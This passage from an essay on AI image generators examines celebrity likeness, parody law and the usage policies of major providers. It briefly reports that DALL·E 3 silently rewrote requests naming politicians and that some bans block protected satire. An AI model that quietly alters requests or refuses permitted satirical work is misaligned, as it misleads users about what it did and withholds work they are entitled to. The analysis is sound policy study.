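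In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the same court protected a comic book whose villains, the Autumn brothers, were half human and half worm. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, brothers with long white hair and albino features, had sued over the comic. The court held that it had turned the Winters into something new, and that fans who wanted pictures of the musicians would not find it a satisfactory substitute.

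Courts are less likely to protect realistic pictures. In 2011 a California appeals court ruled against the maker of a video game that showed the band No Doubt as lifelike avatars performing rock songs, because that is what the band does in real life. A photorealistic generator produces this kind of literal likeness unless the user asks for something else. If the Vantle picture were printed on a T-shirt, its protection would depend heavily on the slogan. A picture of an actor with a vending machine for a body would be much closer to the characters protected in *Winter*.

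An obvious weakness of the test is that it requires judges to interpret art. The *Comedy III* court said that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities might pass the test as comment on celebrity itself, though many of them are based closely on photographs. A provider cannot expect software to make that judgment reliably.

### The altered photograph of Dustin Hoffman

The closest American precedent for an AI picture of an actor with a product is from 1997. *Los Angeles Magazine* digitally altered sixteen famous film stills to dress the actors in that spring's fashions. One still came from *Tootsie*, in which Dustin Hoffman plays an actor who disguises himself as a woman. The magazine kept Hoffman's head and the American flag behind it, but replaced his body with that of a male model wearing a Richard Tyler silk gown and Ralph Lauren heels. The caption named both designers, and a shopping guide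 at the back listed prices and shops.

Nobody had asked Hoffman for permission, and he sued under the Lanham Act, California's unfair competition law and both of the state's publicity rights. He won every claim at trial and was awarded $1.5 million in compensatory damages, $1.5 million in punitive damages and about $270,000 in legal fees. The trial judge considered the picture commercial exploitation.

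The Ninth Circuit reversed. Judge Robert Boochever, in *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001), started from the Supreme Court's core definition of commercial speech, which is speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction." The picture did more than that:

- The designers had not paid for the feature, as far as the record showed. Tyler had never advertised in the magazine, and Ralph Lauren's advertisement elsewhere in the issue did not show shoes.
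- The article was a cover feature in an issue about Hollywood. It mixed fashion photography with humor and comment on classic films, and nobody could separate the commercial parts from the rest.
- The magazine hoped the feature would attract readers, but wanting to sell copies does not turn an article into an advertisement.

Had the same picture run in a Ralph Lauren advertisement, Boochever wrote, the case would have resembled those of Midler, Waits and White.

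Because the picture was not commercial speech, the court required Hoffman to prove actual malice, despite the 1977 ruling. His whole complaint was that the picture portrayed him falsely, and he needed clear and convincing evidence that the editors meant readers to think they were seeing his body. But the table of contents credited "digital magic," small copies of the original stills appeared on the facing page, and most of the actors in the feature were dead. Hoffman also argued that the picture implied his approval, but he lost because he could not show that the editors intended that.

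The magazine won largely on evidence outside the picture: who had paid, where it ran and what was printed around it. None of that evidence would exist yet when a user asked a generator for the picture. The court added in a footnote that the picture was transformative in any case, because it showed a new body in new clothes. Taken literally, this would protect almost every AI picture, because a generator always draws a new body. The later video game rulings make that reading risky.

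California's state courts have followed *Hoffman*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Rolling Stone's "Indie Rock Universe" Editorial Feature Gets First Amendment Protection* (2010) describes a ruling for *Rolling Stone* over a feature that named many independent bands and ran alongside cigarette advertisements. The court treated the feature as editorial content despite the advertisements.

### Artistic works and false endorsement

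A separate protection applies to claims under the Lanham Act. It comes from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), in which Ginger Rogers sued over the title of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two fictional Italian dancers who imitate her and Fred Astaire. A federal appeals court in New York held that such a title is lawful unless it has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. A defendant who passes this *Rogers* test can win without any inquiry into how many people were confused.

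The court dealt with Rogers's publicity claim separately. Oregon law applied, and the court expected that Oregon courts would allow the title unless it was wholly unrelated to the film or was a disguised advertisement for something else.

Other courts extended the *Rogers* test from titles to the contents of artistic works, and the Ninth Circuit applied it to a dog toy. "Bad Spaniels" was a squeaky imitation of a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with "Old No. 7" changed to "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet." In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the test does not apply when a company uses someone else's trademark as a brand for its own goods. The toy maker had said in its complaint that it owned and used the "Bad Spaniels" trademark, so the courts had to decide whether the toy was likely to confuse consumers.

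The joke still counted in that inquiry. Kagan reasoned that a parody that makes its ridicule clear will not often confuse people, because companies rarely mock themselves. *Bad Spaniels on Remand*, an account by the law firm Sunstein, reports that the trial judge then found confusion unlikely, partly because the parody succeeded. He still ruled for Jack Daniel's on a claim that the toy harmed the reputation of the company's famous trademarks, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc.* (2026), an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The toy maker's win took more than ten years in court, and few comedians could afford a case that long.

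The 2023 ruling has narrower consequences for the use of a face than people sometimes suggest when they cite it as removing protection from any joke that makes money. If Vantle's manufacturer printed the actor's face on every can as the drink's logo, the ruling would apply directly and the manufacturer could not rely on *Rogers*. If the manufacturer only ran the kitchen picture as an advertisement, the face would suggest that the actor likes Vantle rather than identify its maker, and the Court did not decide whether that counts as use as a brand. The manufacturer would gain little from that open question, since *Rogers* protects artistic works and an ordinary drinks advertisement is not one.

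A short satirical film containing the actor's AI likeness is better protected. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied *Rogers* to a claim by the drag performer Vicky Vox, who said the animated Netflix series *Q-Force* had copied the performer's likeness. Netflix won because it had not used the likeness as a brand and had not explicitly misled anyone. That protection may not last. Kagan declined to say whether *Rogers* was right even for films, and three justices warned lower courts to handle it with care. The ruling also does not address the right of publicity.

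Justice Sonia Sotomayor also warned about surveys. Some people who said the toy was connected with Jack Daniel's apparently thought so only because they believed every parody needs permission. A survey asking whether the actor had approved the comedian's T-shirt would have the same problem, because people might answer yes on the assumption that the law requires approval.

Kagan's reasoning about self-mockery is weaker for actors, who often do it for pay.

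### Whether a parody has to announce itself

In 2016 Anthony Novak created a Facebook page that looked like the page of the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post announced a recruitment drive and discouraged minorities from applying. Novak deleted comments that called the page fake, and when the department posted a warning about it, he copied the warning onto his page. He took the page down after about 12 hours. The police arrested him for disrupting their operations, and he spent four days in jail before a jury acquitted him.

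Novak sued. In 2019 a federal appeals court let much of the case proceed and wrote that the First Amendment does not depend on whether everybody is in on the joke. The test was how a reasonable reader would understand the parody, even if more gullible readers were fooled. In 2022, however, the court ruled that the officers were immune from the lawsuit because they could reasonably have believed that the First Amendment did not protect Novak when he deleted the comments and copied the warning.

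The satirical newspaper *The Onion* filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that parody works by briefly fooling readers, who see a familiar, serious form and begin to believe it before noticing that the content is absurd. It said that a parody notice at the top would destroy that effect and that a reasonable reader does not need one. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

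The opposing argument is that real audiences include hurried readers and people who see a joke far from its original setting. In 2012, the website of China's *People's Daily* repeated as fact *The Onion*'s announcement that Kim Jong-un was the sexiest man alive. Novak also removed other people's notices, in addition to omitting his own.

*The Onion* seems right that a parody need not carry a disclaimer, but it still has to contain something that gives it away. A news story can do this in its second paragraph. In a single photorealistic picture, the absurdity has to be visible in the frame or in text that stays attached to it. The kitchen picture alone has neither, so a reasonable viewer would go on believing it was real.

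### Satire exemptions in likeness laws

California's section 3344 exempts news, public affairs, sports accounts and political campaigns, but does not mention satire, so a satirist there has to rely on the constitutional tests above. Newer laws do mention it. For example, Tennessee's ELVIS Act treats the use of a likeness for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody as fair use, but only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment." The explicit mention is useful to a satirist in Tennessee, but it adds little protection beyond what the Constitution already provides.

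The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, excludes replicas used for satire, parody, criticism, commentary or scholarship if the work is "bona fide" and the replica is consistent with the "public interest" in it. This exclusion does not depend on the First Amendment, so it could be broader than Tennessee's. But the terms "bona fide" and "public interest" could lead a judge to ask whether a joke was sincere and whether the public needed it, and those questions resemble the ones the Supreme Court refused to ask about Falwell.

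The bill as introduced covers only "highly realistic" replicas, so a plain cartoon of the actor would fall outside it. Offering a tool would not make a company liable for replicas that others publish, unless the tool meets the bill's definition of a product meant for unauthorized replicas of specific people.

The committee replaced the whole text in June, so anyone applying these clauses should check them against the substitute. After the committee's vote, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still listed parody and criticism among the exclusions. It also explains that a user could get a deleted joke back by filing a counter-notice, and the platform would restore the post if nobody sued within 14 days. That delay would make restoration of little use for a joke about this week's news. Someone who knowingly filed a false counter-notice would face a penalty of at least $25,000.

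### Parody and pastiche in Europe

Under European copyright law, a parody need not comment on the work it borrows from. At a New Year's reception in Ghent in 2011, the Flemish nationalist politician Johan Deckmyn handed out calendars whose cover imitated an old *Suske en Wiske* comic book. The original showed a benefactor scattering coins, and Deckmyn's version showed the city's mayor throwing them to people in veils and people of color. In *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humor or mockery. Much of what counts as satire under *Campbell* therefore qualifies as parody in the EU.

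The court added a limit that American law lacks. National judges must strike a fair balance between free expression and the copyright owner's interests, which include a legitimate interest in not having the work associated with a discriminatory message.

EU copyright law also has an exception for *pastiche*, which the court took up in a long German dispute over a two-second sample from the band Kraftwerk. In June 2025 Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, an adviser to the court, proposed that a pastiche must openly imitate the style of existing work, differ noticeably from it and be intended to be recognized as an imitation. His opinion does not bind the court, so a provider would need to check how far the judges followed it.

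Copyright does not cover faces, so the copyright exceptions do not determine what someone may do with an actor's face. National laws on privacy and personality do, and judges weigh them against the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights did so in 2007 in a case about a painting by Otto Mühl, which combined newspaper photographs of real people's faces with painted naked bodies in sexual poses. An Austrian politician had obtained a ban on exhibiting it. The court held, by four votes to three, that the ban violated the right to free expression because the painting was plainly caricature and did not claim to show reality.

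### When the joke advertises a real product

If Vantle's manufacturer ran the picture with the comedian's slogan as a paid advertisement, it would probably still lose the publicity claim in the United States, even though the ad makes fun of both the company and the actor. Samsung's parody defense failed for the same reason in *White*. The court in *Hoffman* drew the same line between advertisements and other expression.

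A company's message can be commercial speech even if it offers nothing for sale. When Michael Jordan entered the basketball Hall of Fame, the publisher Time Inc. gave the supermarket chain Jewel-Osco a free page in a commemorative magazine in return for a promise to stock the magazine in its stores. The chain used the page to congratulate Jordan, displaying its logo and slogan but offering nothing for sale. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the page was commercial speech because it promoted the supermarket's brand.

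The law treats advertising for a protected work differently from advertising for other products. Paramount promoted a *Naked Gun* comedy with the actor Leslie Nielsen's face on a pregnant body, posed like Annie Leibovitz's well-known photograph of Demi Moore. Leibovitz sued for copyright infringement and lost in 1998, although the Supreme Court had said in *Campbell* that a parody used to advertise a product deserves less indulgence than one sold for its own sake. The NO FAKES bill, as introduced, draws a similar line for likenesses. It would allow advertising for a satirical film to use a replica relevant to the film, but an energy drink advertisement would not qualify because the drink is not a satirical work.

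German courts are more generous to satirical advertisements. After Oskar Lafontaine abruptly resigned as finance minister in 1999, the car rental company Sixt ran an advertisement that showed portraits of the cabinet with his crossed out and said that Sixt also leased cars to employees on probation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that Sixt owed him nothing, because the advertisement commented on a political event and did not suggest that he recommended the company. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights accepted similar German rulings about cigarette advertisements that joked about two celebrities by name.

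The Vantle advertisement would be harder to defend even in Germany. Sixt's joke was about something Lafontaine had done, and nobody could think he was promoting the company. The actor has done nothing newsworthy, and the picture shows them smiling and holding up the product.

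## How providers word their rules

Providers have to write their rules, usually in a sentence or two, before the kind of evidence that decided Dustin Hoffman's case exists. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect in their current form on November 20. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 17, 2024, and was still posted in August 2026. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), which governs the FLUX image models, dates from August 4. xAI's acceptable use policy, in which the company calls itself SpaceXSI (2026), took effect on August 14. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are undated.

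None of these five texts contains the word "parody" or "satire," so a user who wants to mock someone has to infer permission from what the bans do not cover.

The bans use four kinds of test. An *intent test* depends on what the user is trying to do, and a *consent test* depends on whether the person shown has agreed. A *viewer test* depends on what people who see the picture would believe. A *subject-matter test* depends only on what the picture shows or the kind of activity it serves. Most providers use more than one. Microsoft's policy for Image Creator and Adobe's guidelines for generative AI features also include a condition about harm.

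| Test | Provider and date | What the clause bans | What lifts the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Google, December 2024 | Impersonating a living or dead person "in order to deceive" | Explicit disclosure |
| Intent | SpaceXSI (xAI), August 2026 | "Deceptively impersonating a real person"; fabricating "endorsements" | Nothing in the clause |
| Intent and harm | Microsoft, undated | Content that is "intentionally deceptive" and likely to hurt the public interest | Nothing in the clause |
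| Consent and viewer | OpenAI, November 2026 | Using a likeness "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Consent |
| Consent | Black Forest Labs, August 2026 | Realistic pictures of a real person that are degrading, defamatory or misleading, among other things | "Verified, documented, and informed consent" |
| Viewer | Black Forest Labs, August 2026 | False pictures of people or events "likely to deceive a reasonable viewer" | "Appropriate or lawful disclosures" |
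| Viewer and harm | Adobe, undated | Spreading deceptive content that "could lead to real-world harm" | Nothing in the clause |
| Subject matter | Midjourney, undated | "Offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" | Nothing in the clause |
| Subject matter | OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and Midjourney | Use in political campaigns | Nothing in the clauses |

### What the clauses cover

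OpenAI's likeness clause applies when the person has not consented and the use "could" confuse people about what is authentic. That is a low threshold, since almost any photorealistic picture of a famous person could confuse somebody. The Lanham Act requires that confusion be likely, which is harder to show.

The phrase "confuse authenticity" is also ambiguous. It could mean making people take the picture for a real photograph, or making them think the person approved of what it shows. Suppose Vantle's manufacturer runs a cartoon of the actor above the words "my favorite drink." Nobody would take the drawing for a photograph, but many readers might think the actor had agreed to the ad. OpenAI's separate ban on deceit and impersonation probably covers the cartoon, but the likeness clause covers it only on the second reading. OpenAI's *Usage policies* already had the same words in late 2025,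 and the company's note on the latest revision mentions no change to them.

One Black Forest Labs clause sets a higher threshold by banning a picture only if it is likely to deceive a reasonable viewer and carries no suitable notice. The deception test is close to the one a federal appeals court used in 2019 for Anthony Novak's imitation police page. Another clause bans realistic pictures that show a real person in a degrading or misleading way without that person's documented consent. A cartoon of a senator as a weeping toddler is therefore allowed, but a photorealistic version needs documented consent, which a senator is unlikely to give.

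Google's impersonation rule is the most permissive for satirists. It bans impersonating someone only when the user does so without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive, and an honest joke isn't meant to deceive. But Google also bans "the insulting of others," in the same line as harassment and bullying, and nearly all caricature insults somebody. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. "Artistic" is the closest any of the five providers comes to mentioning satire. Google decides when to make an exception, so a comedian can't count on one before making the picture.

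Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of an attempt to violate privacy, while the policy itself refers only to consent that the law requires. Read literally, the help page would forbid any caricature of a head of state made without consent. Google probably has private people's photographs in mind, but anyone relying on the help page alone could misapply the rule.

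xAI is the only one of the five to name endorsements. The word appears in a list with documents, credentials and signatures, so a user could argue that it refers to forged paperwork. A fabricated picture of an actor recommending a drink seems to fit its ordinary meaning just as well. SpaceXSI also forbids portraying a person "in a false light," a term from American privacy law for publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone. Courts limit that claim in ways the policy does not explain. Without those limits the phrase would cover most satire, since exaggeration puts its target in a false light by design. The clause does appear under a heading about violating privacy or publicity rights, which suggests that xAI means the legal claim.

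Midjourney's rules are the strictest on tone. Users may not make images that are "inherently disrespectful," or images of real people that could be used to harass, defame or otherwise harm them. Midjourney also forbids images made "to attempt to or to actually deceive" anyone. The words "actually deceive" do not require intent, so a comedian has arguably broken the rule if a picture meant as a joke fools a few readers. The rules also apply to images made in private.

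Under two clauses in the table, disclosure can make an otherwise prohibited image acceptable, but it does not always make the image lawful. A clear disclaimer on Vantle's advertisement would satisfy Google's impersonation clause and probably Black Forest Labs' viewer clause, but it would not defeat the actor's publicity claim in California. Both companies have separate, general clauses that forbid violating other people's rights, but an advertiser who reads only the passage about deception could easily miss them.

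Several providers also forbid users from hiding where a picture came from. Black Forest Labs and xAI ban tampering with watermarks and provenance data. Google bans claiming that a person alone made the content, and Midjourney bans intentionally misleading people about an image's "nature or source."

### Campaign pictures

OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and Midjourney ban campaign use altogether. Andrew Cuomo's subway advertisement would have broken all three policies, even though he had approved the use of his own face. xAI's policy has no such ban. Google forbids misleading claims about democratic processes when the user intends to deceive, which leaves room for honest campaign material.

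The bans on campaign uses are almost the opposite of the law. California's section 3344 requires no consent for them, and American courts give political speech their strongest protection. A private company is free to be stricter, and a flat ban means it doesn't have to decide which candidate's picture is misleading. OpenAI reserves the right to make case-by-case exceptions to its policies for approved partners.

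The broader the ban, the more satire it restricts. OpenAI's word "campaigning" suggests organized work for a candidate or a cause. Midjourney's ban is broader. It forbids images made "to try to influence the outcome of an election," which includes the work of an editorial cartoonist who hopes that readers will vote differently.

### Where OpenAI mentions satire

OpenAI discusses satire outside its usage policies, in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report from March 2025. There, OpenAI explains why it stopped trying to block every picture of an adult public figure, and says the change could benefit "educational, historical, satirical and political speech." This remark is weaker than a permission, but it is the best evidence that OpenAI wants its generator to draw political satire. The company also admitted that it had trouble separating bullying from self-deprecating humor, and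 said it would be more permissive in such cases than it had been with its earlier DALL·E generators.

Joanne Jang described the same decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, noting that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person shown are unclear for public figures. OpenAI created an opt-out list, but it does not specify what the generator may draw of people who have not opted out.

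OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), a page of guidance for users, followed four months later. It doesn't mention satire, and it has a much stricter rule, which forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The rule makes no exception for politicians or obvious jokes. A user may ask in words for a picture of a president as a baby, but may not upload the official portrait and ask for the same thing. The rule makes sense for a photograph of a neighbor, but both methods produce much the same picture of a president. The page still covers Sora, which OpenAI has closed, and the November 2026 policies contain no general ban on edits, so it isn't clear how far the older rule still applies.

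In a note on safety tests, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists "religious satire" among less common categories "that should be protected against," along with fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. The note doesn't define the term or explain why it is included. A cartoon of a president as the infant in a nativity scene could count as religious satire or as political satire, which OpenAI welcomed in 2025.

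OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, covers political content more generally. Under the October 2025 edition, which the company has since revised, a model may write persuasive political material about a named politician if the material addresses a broad audience, but not if it is designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. One of the approved examples is a speech for "Candidate X," although the same passage includes a reminder that the usage policies forbid campaigning, so a campaign may not use the speech the model is allowed to write. A provider could likewise have separate rules for which pictures its model may make and how people may use them.

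The Model Spec also shows how little an intent test can do when a user makes a request. OpenAI instructs its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask users their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. A model should refuse someone who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would otherwise have helped. It should therefore refuse a fraudster who explains the Vantle scheme, but it can't tell one who describes only the kitchen and the can from any other user. OpenAI acknowledges that scams are hard to address through the model's behavior because they concern what people do with the content afterward, and it leaves them mainly to other parts of the system.

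### Microsoft and Adobe

Microsoft's Image Creator policy is narrower than the others on deception. It covers only content that is deliberately deceptive and likely to harm the public interest, and its examples concern health, safety, elections and civic participation. A false endorsement of an energy drink hardly fits that description, unless the drink is dangerous. The actor would have to rely on Microsoft's general ban on activity that significantly harms other people, which might not cover the advertisement either. The policy is much broader on mockery. It bans targeting individuals with "insults, degrading or demeaning images," which, read literally, could include the cartoon of the president.

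Microsoft's threshold has varied. In older terms for a business version of its Copilot assistant, Microsoft banned content that "could mislead or deceive others," including deceptive impersonation, without mentioning the public interest. The same picture of the actor could therefore be allowed under one product's wording and forbidden under another's.

Adobe forbids users to "disseminate" deceptive content that could cause real-world harm. The verb fits the argument by Bariach and colleagues that most of the harm comes with distribution. An advertising agency that makes a mock-up of the actor with the can and shows it only to the actor has probably not disseminated anything deceptive. But Adobe's generator has no way to detect whether a user disseminates an image. As a cruder safeguard, Adobe also kept pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump out of the training data for its Firefly model,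 according to The Stack's *Adobe's new generative AI model won't give you an image*.

### Four requests under the four tests

Applying the tests to the same requests shows most clearly how they differ. Suppose a user wants four pictures: a cartoon of a president as a baby, a photorealistic image of a president in an arrest that never happened, the film actor with the can of Vantle, and a photorealistic image of a singer backing a candidate. None of the people shown has consented, and the user gives no reason for the requests.

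The table considers one rule of each kind separately. The intent column uses Google's impersonation clause, the viewer column uses Black Forest Labs' "reasonable viewer" clause, and the subject-matter column uses Midjourney's rules on public figures and elections. The consent column uses OpenAI's 2025 rule on editing photographs, the purest example of its kind, and so assumes the user uploads a photograph of the person.

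| Request | Intent | Consent | Viewer | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President as a baby, cartoon | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Probably banned as disrespectful |
| President under arrest, photorealistic | Depends on the purpose | Banned | Banned without a notice | Probably banned as inflammatory |
| Actor with the can | Depends on the purpose | Banned | Probably banned without a notice | Allowed |
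| Singer backing a candidate | Depends on the purpose | Banned | Banned without a notice | Banned if meant to influence the election |

The consent test gives the same answer in every case, so it doesn't distinguish jokes from fraud. The intent test could, but in three of the four cases it depends on a fact the provider doesn't have. The provider can apply the other two tests using the request alone, but they give opposite answers for the baby and the actor.

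The baby cartoon should be the easiest of the four. It is unflattering and nobody could believe it, which puts it close to the *Hustler* advertisement in American law. OpenAI's current likeness clause would allow it because a cartoon baby can't confuse anyone about authenticity. Midjourney's wording still prohibits it because the test is offensiveness, and satire is meant to offend. Midjourney's moderators are no better placed to judge offensiveness than the jurors in *Falwell* were to judge outrageousness.

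The providers come closest to agreeing on the invented arrest. OpenAI says that convincing political deepfakes of real people violate its usage policies, and xAI could cite its clauses on defamation and false light. Google's impersonation clause fits poorly, because someone who fabricates an arrest isn't pretending to be the president. Its clause on misleading claims about governmental processes fits better, but it also requires intent to deceive. If the user puts the arresting officers in clown costumes, a reasonable viewer will probably see a joke, and Black Forest Labs' viewer clause no longer applies. Its ban on realistic, degrading pictures might still apply, and so might Midjourney's ban on inflammatory ones.

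The picture of the actor with the can shows the main gap in subject-matter rules. It is pleasant, apolitical and flattering, so a filter for offensive images of public figures would not flag it, even though it is the picture the fraudster needs. Midjourney would have to fall back on its general rule against deception. The viewer test does better, since people would probably believe that the actor had been paid to hold the can. But it allows the comedian's version only if the slogan is on the can and not in a caption.

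In the singer's case, the campaign bans matter more than any of the tests of honesty. Suppose the singer supports the candidate and asks for a poster that says so. The singer has consented and the poster deceives nobody, but OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and Midjourney all forbid the campaign to use it. xAI's ban on fabricated endorsements is better aimed, because it depends on whether the endorsement is real. Intent is a poor guide here too. The creator of a "Swifties for Trump" picture may have had different intentions from Trump, who reposted it, but a provider deals only with the creator. Black Forest Labs tries to address this by making users promise not to "allow others" to use its output in forbidden ways, though a user can hardly stop a stranger from taking a screenshot.

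Each of the honesty tests would miss something even with full information. A consent test would allow a picture that misleads buyers if, for example, an actor accepted a fee to be shown enjoying a drink they had never tasted. A viewer test ignores harm that doesn't depend on deception, such as the unpaid use of a famous face in an advertisement with a disclaimer. An intent test excuses a person who posts the picture without text and without thinking about how others will read it.

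### TikTok's endorsement rules

TikTok's 2023 community guidelines contained a more specific rule than any of these providers has written. They banned AI-made media of public figures used for endorsements but allowed artistic uses, such as showing a celebrity doing a popular dance. TikTok replaced that rule in 2024. The new version required creators to label realistic AI content, warned that such content could be harmful even with a label, and banned content that falsely showed a public figure endorsing a political position or commercial product.

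Under that rule, the picture of Taylor Swift as Uncle Sam would have been banned even with a label. The comedian's Vantle post might also have been banned, since it shows an actor appearing to promote a drink and the rule had no clear exception for jokes about endorsements. The rule gave the actor more protection than Google's or Black Forest Labs' wording, under which disclosure can lift the ban. But a satirist could not safely use a realistic fake endorsement to mock endorsements, which is much of the Vantle joke's purpose.

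When TikTok rewrote its guidelines in 2025, it replaced the endorsement wording with a general ban on AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance or harms individuals. A misleading fake political endorsement still falls under that ban fairly easily. An energy drink is not obviously a matter of public importance, so the actor would have to argue that the post caused harm, or rely on TikTok's rules on fraud and impersonation.

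TikTok's advertising policy still bans false endorsements, so the stricter rule now applies to paid posts. The court in *Hoffman* made roughly the same distinction. TikTok can apply such a rule because, unlike an image provider, it sells the advertisement and knows who bought it.

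## How providers enforce the rules and how often they err

Image providers rarely know what a picture is for, so several have decided in advance which people their generators may depict, to try to avoid judging individual pictures.

### Blocking names

In 2022 Midjourney stopped drawing Xi Jinping, China's president. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* reported that no other world leader had this protection. Midjourney drew a photorealistic portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters when PetaPixel asked for one, but gave only a warning when the same request named Xi.

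Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told users in a chat that the block on pictures of Xi was meant to "minimize drama." He said political satire was "pretty not-okay" in China and feared that it would at some point endanger users there. The danger may have been real, but the block applied everywhere, so a cartoonist in Chicago couldn't use Midjourney to draw Xi either. It also targeted satire whether or not a picture would have deceived anyone.

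In March 2024, ahead of that year's presidential election, Midjourney also blocked images of Biden and Donald Trump. O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, writes that when reporters asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands at the beach, they received a warning about a banned prompt. A second attempt set off an "abuse alert." Until a few days earlier, users had been making pictures of Biden eating ice cream and Trump in a tiny electric car.

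Midjourney had been under pressure. That month the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had published *Fake Image Factories*, a test of four generators using 40 prompts. CCDH reported that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, and O'Brien puts the rate for Midjourney at 65%. Holz told users that political speech was not very interesting and that policing it was not a good use of time. The company listed 11 employees on its website, and a name filter is about the cheapest safeguard a company of that size can run. The block, which Holz called temporary, was still in force that August, according to Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, an audit for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources.

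OpenAI's older generator, DALL·E 3, used a less visible method, in which software rewrote requests before an image was made. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) submitted requests that all named an American politician. Only 1% of the rewritten versions still contained a politician's name, and most of those did because the software treated "Vance" as a first name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for "a Caucasian male politician." A count of refusals would miss these cases because the user still got a picture, even though a joke about Walz doesn't work with a stranger in his place.

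### OpenAI's opt-out list

In March 2025, OpenAI decided to stop blocking public figures as a class. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by Joanne Jang, described the decision as part of a shift from blanket refusals to a more precise approach focused on real-world harm. Jang did not want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment. The company instead created a list open to anyone its models could depict, which CJR reports people join by filling in a form.

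The opt-out list spares OpenAI from defining a public figure, but it also lets the targets of satire prevent it. A senator who joins the list can stop ChatGPT from drawing cartoons that the First Amendment plainly protects. The court in *Cardtoons* refused to give baseball players this kind of veto.

The list is also an incomplete defense against false endorsement because it protects only people who know about it. An image generator can still show an actor who has never heard of the form holding a can of Vantle. Jang did not mention any way for actors to permit jokes but forbid advertisements, though many would probably want to.

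### Consent on Sora

Sora, which OpenAI released in the fall of 2025, had the opposite default. A user could create a "cameo," later renamed a "character," from their own face and voice. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that the owner decided who could use it, could withdraw permission at any time and could see every video that used it, including other people's drafts. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who had not made one. It told CJR that it treated Sora differently from ChatGPT because highly realistic video and audio raised greater concerns about likeness, misuse and deception.

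Sora's system suited the Vantle problem well, since a fraudster would have needed the actor's permission. It suited satire poorly because people in power who disliked being mocked could refuse permission. Even people who joined could rule out most caricature by switching on extra restrictions that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. Some people did enjoy being mocked. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let users show him causing a scene on an airplane, and reportedly reposted a video of himself having a meltdown at Starbucks.

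Dead people could not make or refuse a cameo. Users made videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. changes his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*. Others showed the comedian Robin Williams talking on a park bench, and his daughter Zelda begged fans to stop sending her such videos.

King's daughter Bernice objected as well, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of him. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a joint statement with the King estate. OpenAI acknowledged that people have free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. An estate's representatives could ask the company to stop the use of a likeness. OpenAI did not make clear how it would distinguish historical figures from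 public figures.

Bernice King wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness." Her understandable complaint was about disrespect, not people being deceived into buying or believing something. The remedy also went beyond the state laws on dead people's identities, which mostly cover commercial use. If every estate may veto disrespectful pictures, a provider can't offer much satire about history.

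OpenAI's software failed to apply a clear rule in Bryan Cranston's case. *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2* (2025) reports that Sora generated the actor's voice and likeness during its invitation-only release, although OpenAI already required people to opt in. Cranston alerted the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* describes a joint statement by Cranston, the union, OpenAI and leading talent agencies.

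Two of those agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had already opted their clients out. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rights holders could not realistically find every use of their material. This is a good argument against relying on complaints. Cranston is famous and has a union, but a less well-known performer might never learn that such a video exists.

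When OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026, it also ended Sora's consent system, which required people to grant access to their likenesses. OpenAI's usage policies still mention consent, but they offer less protection because a user of an ordinary image generator can simply claim to have the person's permission.

### One request on its way through OpenAI's checks

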